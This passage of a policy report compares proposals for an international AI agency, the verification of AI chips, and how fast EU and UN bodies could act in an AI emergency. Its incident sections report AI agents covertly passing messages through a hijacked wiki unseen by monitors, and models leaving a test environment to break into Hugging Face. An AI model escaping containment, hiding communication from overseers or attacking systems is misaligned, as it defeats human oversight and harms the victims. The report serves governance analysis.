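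The members of the Executive Council would pay for the agency and set their own shares. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the IAEA spends roughly €150 million of its regular budget on nuclear verification each year, less than Alphabet invested on an average day in 2025. But a budget that needs consensus gives each government another veto. Both governments were also late in paying the UN in 2026.

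A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions and then "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member with credible evidence could take these steps against members or non-members, and the Council would review them. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice and removing or destroying its large chip clusters, but it could still be a target afterwards.

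Such threats might deter a small country with one data centre. They are much less believable against the United States or China, since bombing a nuclear power could start a far worse war. The agreement would last between those two only if each preferred a joint halt to a race and could see that the other was complying. These are the conditions for stability in Aarne and Petrie's model. The draft includes good ways to check compliance, but no agency can make a halt more attractive to a government that expects to win the race.

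Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route in which the United States and China begin with joint declarations and transparency measures. They recommend hotlines between the two governments too. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 is similar to a hotline, but doesn't commit either to further steps.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would leave the inspection of companies mainly to national governments. It would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

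Suppose a Brazilian company trains a model and builds it into a medical scanner for export. Brazil's regulator licenses the company, and the organisation checks whether the regulator has adequate powers and staff. Other member countries admit the scanner if the regulator passes, but otherwise their customs officers turn away all Brazilian AI products, including the scanner. Companies that want to export would then lobby for better regulation at home.

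In one version of the standards, each country would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers. To certify a country, the organisation would assess both whether it had these rules and whether its government enforced them.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation would be part of the UN, an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and companies. They suggest that countries with advanced AI industries should have more influence on its board, which would also include other countries, technical experts and civil society. The IAEA's board similarly reserves seats for the countries that are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time.

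National governments would pay most of the cost, because their regulators would do the daily work. A small country could instead ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would be cheaper than building its own team of AI specialists, but the country would still have to impose any penalties.

Aviation has used a similar method for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines but can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against the same standards and restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when the FAA restored the rating after Mexican reforms.

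The method works less well against a country as powerful as the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, another model for the proposal, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which can make banks reluctant to deal with them. In 2016 its assessors found that American authorities often couldn't find out who really owned a company, but the Task Force never listed the United States.

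A refusal by Washington would be even harder to punish in AI, because European members would have to exclude goods and services that relied on American models, which many of their companies couldn't yet replace. Trager and colleagues propose making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that members would apply them automatically instead of debating each case. They acknowledge that if a key country left, others might follow until the scheme became much weaker or collapsed. Members could easily sustain an automatic ban against Brazil, but they would probably repeal it before applying it to the United States.

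The organisation could start without either great power, as a club that other countries could join later. The EU would be a natural founder, because the AI Act already restricts access to a large market. But certification would be based on a whole country's regulation rather than on a company's model, as under the Act, so a careful developer in a badly regulated country could lose access too.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected military agreements to take longer and private companies were doing most frontier development. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its army secretly built a more dangerous model. Software is another gap, since customs officers who can stop a scanner at the border have no way to keep someone from downloading the model inside it.

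### What nuclear inspectors missed, and what they found

The IAEA's inspections depend on a bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. The agency accounts for the material, so if a reactor received 100 fuel rods and inspectors can find only 95, the government must explain the difference.

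This method failed in Iraq because it covered only what the government had declared. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on nuclear weapons in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency discovered the size of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave its inspectors much wider access.

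The IAEA then began to look for what governments hadn't declared. It used environmental samples, which can reveal tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, and accepted intelligence from its members. According to Trager and colleagues, it protected members' sources by limiting the intelligence to a few staff, who signed confidentiality agreements. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which makes countries report more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

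More than 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but any country can refuse to join or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. An AI agency would need the powers the protocol grants from the start. An agency that checked only declared data centres could give the United States and China false confidence in each other, which might be worse than having no agency.

North Korea shows what can happen when inspectors do find a problem. In 1992 their samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The following year the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the 90-day notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for energy aid. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left in January 2003,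 claiming it needed to give only one more day's notice, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Security Council sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

Detection did some good in this case, because it led to a freeze that lasted about eight years. A similar delay in AI could be very valuable. But the IAEA can only report a violation, and governments decide what happens next. Scher and colleagues would require a country to give up its chips before it leaves the agreement, to try to close the loophole North Korea used. North Korea would surely have ignored such a clause, and so might any country determined enough to withdraw.

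The nuclear treaty has still done better than many people expected in the 1960s. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and three of those, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. A treaty against superintelligence would have much less room for failure if one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone.

The IAEA also has an easier political task. It routinely inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency would have to inspect mainly the United States and China. Each would have to let the other inspect its most valuable companies through the agency, which no nuclear power has had to accept from the IAEA.

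### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty with both trade restrictions and payments. It helped remove 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. The trade ban that Barrett considered so important had an exception that closely resembles certification. Members could trade with a country that hadn't joined if they agreed that it was following the rules, so a government could keep its trade without signing.

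The payments were for countries such as China and India, which had done little to damage the ozone layer and wanted to provide their growing populations with refrigerators. They held back from joining until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. If a factory has to buy equipment for $3 million instead of $2 million, for example, the fund can cover the difference. It has since approved more than $4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Poorer countries also got more time to make the switch.

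An AI agency could copy much of this arrangement. Countries without frontier developers could get computing time, training and access to safe models in return for reporting their chip clusters. Trager and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI technologies, and the draft from Scher and colleagues would let only members buy AI chips freely. These incentives would appeal to Kenya or Indonesia, but they wouldn't persuade the United States or China, which already have what the agency would offer.

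Companies also found substitutes for most ozone-depleting chemicals, and some of the largest producers expected to profit from selling them. A frontier developer that can't train a larger model has no such substitute to sell. It could work more on applications of existing models, but so could its competitors, and its investors put in money expecting much more than that.

Measuring gases in the atmosphere also helps to expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had unexpectedly risen. Researchers later used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without needing permission to inspect a factory. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A secret AI training run may use a lot of electricity, but it releases nothing that would reveal it to a laboratory in another country.

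### What 224 studies found about treaties

The ozone and nuclear treaties are famous, so they may not be typical. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on a wider range of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, as the study's leader explained on Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

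The study found that treaties on trade and finance were the only group that consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security mostly did not. Some reports exaggerate the study's scope. *Lessons for COP30*, for example, calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of them.

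Enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, cautiously advise policymakers that it "could" make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Their caution is justified because governments don't add enforcement at random. They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case that intention, rather than the penalties, would explain the better results.

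Trager and colleagues use the study to support their proposed trade restrictions, but it is weaker evidence for them than it looks. A trade treaty asks governments to lower tariffs, which they control directly, and their exporters benefit quickly when tariffs fall. An AI treaty would instead use trade to punish countries over how they supervise AI developers. The finding on enforcement is more relevant, and it supports both designs over a treaty that contains only promises.

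The researchers also found that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments consider normal, not through slower legal processes. If an AI treaty worked the same way, an agency could have some influence before it punished anyone, for example by making it embarrassing to run a large data centre without declaring it. But this pressure works best on governments that care what the others think, and those may not be the governments most likely to cheat.

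### Can inspectors check AI?

AI resembles nuclear technology most in its hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies supply most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an arrangement with the United States, so its disputed status needn't keep it out of an AI agreement.

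Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with the computing power of 100,000 H100s are difficult to hide because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence services could probably also locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 is well below what they expect inspectors to detect from outside. To find smaller clusters, a government would have to use sales records, tax data and interviews with technicians, so the check would depend on that government's honesty.

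Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine what the chips are doing. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent large training runs while still letting a company serve its customers. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and repeat part of a declared job to check the result. Similar methods already work on a large scale in the nuclear industry, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

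Automatic checks inside the chips would be less intrusive, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that secure versions would take two to five more years, so inspectors would need physical access at first. Of the main methods, Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into chips. An agency could therefore begin by tracking sales before governments agreed to let anyone into a data centre.

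Public bodies have more experience with testing models. In 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This was useful practice for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results. But both companies cooperated voluntarily, and the institutes weren't looking for hidden models. Testing a known model can't rule out that its developer has others it hasn't disclosed.

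Software differs from nuclear material in ways that make cheating easier. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the owner's stock. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft agreement would allow, and had released many of them for anyone to download. An agency could restrict further training, but neither it nor the European Commission could recall the released models.

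The draft also relies on a distinction between training new models and running existing ones. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't seem likely to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could let companies run them. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so under an agreement made now, inspectors would have to check what models were working on as well as how large they were. Scher and colleagues had warned that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

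Finding experts would also be a problem. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, so they had experts to send to the IAEA, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. An agency would have to compete with their salaries, as the EU's AI Office already does, or rely on explanations from the developers it was supposed to check. A joint research laboratory might help attract specialists by giving them interesting work, but it would also add to the knowledge the agency had to protect.

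### Could the agency itself become dangerous?

An organisation that can find every large computer, question researchers and forbid new models would have a lot of power over citizens as well as companies. A government could label a critic's work as prohibited research, or use reports on data centres to spy on the centres' customers. Two governments with a joint veto over the world's AI could also protect their own companies from new competitors.

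Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the race is more dangerous. They say that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This reply is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but less so for those who think it is decades away, because they would have to accept the drawbacks of the agency's powers now to prevent a remote danger.

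The draft has several safeguards. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Whistleblowers can report anonymously and get asylum abroad. A country that attacks another to stop a violation must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. But the Executive Council judges whether the attack was justified, and the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a complaint against itself. An independent court would be a better safeguard, though neither government is likely to accept one.

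Capture is a greater danger for a weaker agency. Companies could send their experts to every meeting and gradually shape the standards to match what they already do. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable wood. Its assembly has three chambers, for environmental, social and economic members, with equal voting power. A similar assembly for AI would prevent developers from outvoting everyone else, although they would still know more than the other members. Trager and colleagues also suggest electing staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region.

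Governments might also use the agency to steal secrets. This is one reason Trager and colleagues would let national regulators inspect companies in their own countries, so that no foreign inspector would see an American laboratory's methods. But the agency's standards could then fall behind technical progress. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the agency should lower its computation threshold by a factor of ten, but the US government might keep the discovery secret to protect its lead.

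Countries outside the two great powers would be safest if they had a say before the agency existed. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply chain that any tracking system would need. Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might join the Executive Council. These countries could agree to open their factories to inspectors only if they get a seat or an independent appeals process. They would have to do so early, because their cooperation matters most before the chips are registered.

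## How quickly could these bodies act in an AI emergency?

Treaties and inspections take months or years to have an effect, but an AI agent can do serious damage in a weekend. Most of the steps between an incident and a response have no deadline. The European Commission could legally act within days of an incident, although its first cases under the AI Act have moved much more slowly. The UN Security Council could meet within hours, but the United States or China could veto any order.

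### Years, weeks and seconds

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. EU lawmakers can be faster. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which led Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, to say that "politics can move just as quickly as technology", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

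On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, it would release about 20 models in the time the EU took to pass the Omnibus.

Developers can halt a system faster still. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But someone has to notice the problem first. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, partly to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, none of the monitoring in place caught this activity, and outside researchers eventually found it.

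### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The models carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

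Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post, 高 reported. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But according to Foo (2026), Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same about its own models' hacking. Both accounts could be true, since a confidential message to the Commission doesn't automatically reach members of the Parliament. The officials didn't say when the message arrived, so it is unclear how much warning they had.

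The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. In July the Commission could have asked questions but not compelled answers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an association of smaller European technology firms described the timing as "an uncomfortable coincidence" and Europe's response as "silence".

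### A similar incident today

Suppose that on Monday, 7 December 2026, an American developer discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into a European hosting company. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and the agent runs on a model on sale in Europe.

**The developer's report.** The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does, and its deadlines depend on the harm:

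- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The first report is therefore due by Saturday, 12 December. The count starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

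The example leaves out two legal difficulties. One is that the model might be unreleased. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July incident probably fell outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

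It can also be unclear whether an incident is serious enough to trigger the code's reporting deadlines. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". OpenAI did file one on the wiki incident, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied to it.

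The Commission can set a deadline for the developer to answer an information request, but Article 91 sets no deadline for the Commission to send one. The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began. At that pace, the developer in the example would receive one on 29 December. The answers can take much longer. In late November, four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts about their incidents.

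Article 92 sets no time limit for the evaluation either. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to Uuk, the Board next meets in early March, though the Office could presumably consult it in writing sooner. The Office hasn't yet announced an evaluation that would show how long one takes. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation of the July incident on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A full evaluation of a model could easily take longer.

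Article 93 sets no deadline for corrective measures, and a withdrawal doesn't strictly need an evaluation first, so the Commission could in theory request one before Christmas. It would more likely start with talks.

Lawfare considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring them back binding. A less urgent case, against the social network X, took two years from opening to first fine. The TikTok case shows how quickly a credible threat can work, but the threat relied on a power to impose temporary measures, and Article 93 of the AI Act doesn't mention such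 a power.

**Court review.** The developer would have about two months to challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, but the developer could ask the court to suspend it. When TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged a decision under the Digital Markets Act in November 2023, the court took less than three months to refuse a suspension and eight months to reject the case. An ordinary case takes about a year and a half.

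**The UN.** No developer has a duty to tell the UN about an incident, so the Secretary-General might learn of it from the news. He could alert the Security Council the same day under Article 99 of the Charter, and the Council's president would then have to call a meeting. The Charter sets no deadline for the alert, and the Council's rules set none for the meeting.

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But in 2020 it took 100 days to endorse Guterres's call for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. A permanent member can't veto the decision to hold a meeting, but the United States would almost certainly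 veto a resolution ordering an American company to shut down its model.

| Step | Legal time limit | Pace in earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a serious cyber breach | Five days under the code; no fixed number in the AI Act | Not public for the July incident |
| Commission requests information | No deadline | 22 days after its powers began |
| AI Office evaluates the model | No deadline | None announced; METR's investigation appeared after five weeks |
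| Commission requests a corrective measure | No deadline | None under the AI Act; 105 days to a binding promise from TikTok |
| Developer goes to court | About two months to sue; no deadline for a judgment | About 18 months on average |
| Secretary-General alerts the Security Council | No deadline | Rarely used |
| Security Council meets and votes | No deadline | Two days from Guterres's 2023 letter on Gaza to the American veto |

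None of these steps would stop the agent while it was attacking the hosting company. Only the developer, the victim or whoever runs the computers could do that. The EU could make the developer explain what happened and prevent a repeat, which is still valuable if thousands of other companies are running the same model.

### Authority granted in advance

A body can respond faster if it already has the necessary powers, because getting them is the slowest part. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU ministers took eight days to give Ukrainian refugees the right to live and work in the EU. They could act so quickly because the EU already had a law for sudden mass arrivals, which it had passed in 2001 after the wars in Yugoslavia and had never used. Writing such a law during the crisis would probably have taken months.

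The AI Act gives the Commission a similar advantage over the UN, because national governments have already agreed that the Commission may restrict a dangerous model. They don't have to negotiate this during an incident, when multilateral talks are too slow, as officials in RAND's European exercises found. But the advantage extends only to powers the law already grants. If the Commission also needed the power to order temporary shutdowns, adding it would take eight months even if lawmakers moved as fast as they did on the Omnibus.

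### How the WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, has authority granted in advance to respond to disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. He has to ask a committee of experts for advice, but the decision is his. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it. The country where an outbreak starts can object but has no veto.

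The WHO took a month to declare an emergency over COVID-19. It learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided, so Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited. The committee met again on 30 January, and he declared an emergency that day, when the WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

Declaring an emergency let Tedros issue recommendations, but these are non-binding under the regulations, and the WHO can't penalise a government that ignores them. He advised against unnecessary travel restrictions, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many other governments did very little for weeks, and an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

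A UN official with the power to declare an AI emergency might get the world's attention within days, but the US and Chinese governments would still decide what their companies had to do. The official would also depend on those governments for information. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible emergency, but no government has a comparable duty to tell the UN about an AI incident.

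### Thresholds, hotlines and standing teams

Agreeing in advance on which incidents count would save officials from arguing about definitions during an emergency, but the threshold for reporting can be set too high. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, in one case more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The July incident arguably fell outside all four. Arnold and Llerena would also include unexpected behaviour and security failures that haven't yet hurt anyone. They would accept a simple notice first where detailed reporting would get in the way of the response. This seems better than making developers wait until they know how much harm they have caused.

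Thresholds are riskier when they trigger expensive action automatically. In 2009 some European governments had contracts that required them to buy vaccines once the WHO declared an influenza pandemic. The disease was milder than feared, and the governments had to resell, donate or destroy millions of doses. An AI threshold should therefore trigger a duty to inform at first, rather than a shutdown.

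Hotlines such as the planned channel between the United States and China could spread a warning within minutes if someone chooses to call. The EU could prepare its own hotlines. As Arnold and Llerena point out, Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Governments would have to sign these agreements before an emergency, because their lawyers would be unlikely to finish them during one.

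A standing technical team could then find out what had happened. Küsters suggests aviation as a model, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones. The UN also has a precedent, because the Secretary-General can send experts from an existing list to investigate a suspected chemical attack without asking the Security Council. When rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013, a UN team was already in the city to examine earlier allegations. It reached the area five days later and confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks. It still needed the Syrian government's consent, and its mandate didn't let it say who had fired the rockets. The General Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to keep a similar list of AI experts, but they would need the developer's logs, which only the developer or its government could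 provide.

All these remedies would make it easier to act quickly on poor evidence. Between 16 and 21 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose model it used. A regulator that acted on a guess during those five days might have shut down the wrong company's model, cutting off the hospitals and businesses that relied on it.

A mistaken emergency order does less harm if it is short. Suppose that halting a model costs its European users €20 million a day, and that a halt would prevent €1 billion of damage if the model were out of control. A one-day halt is worthwhile if the chance that the model is out of control is above 2%, but a 14-day halt only if it is above 28%. The Commission could therefore reasonably order a brief halt on weak evidence, as long as the order lapsed unless investigators found more. It would need a new power to do this, because Article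 93 has no procedure for temporary orders.
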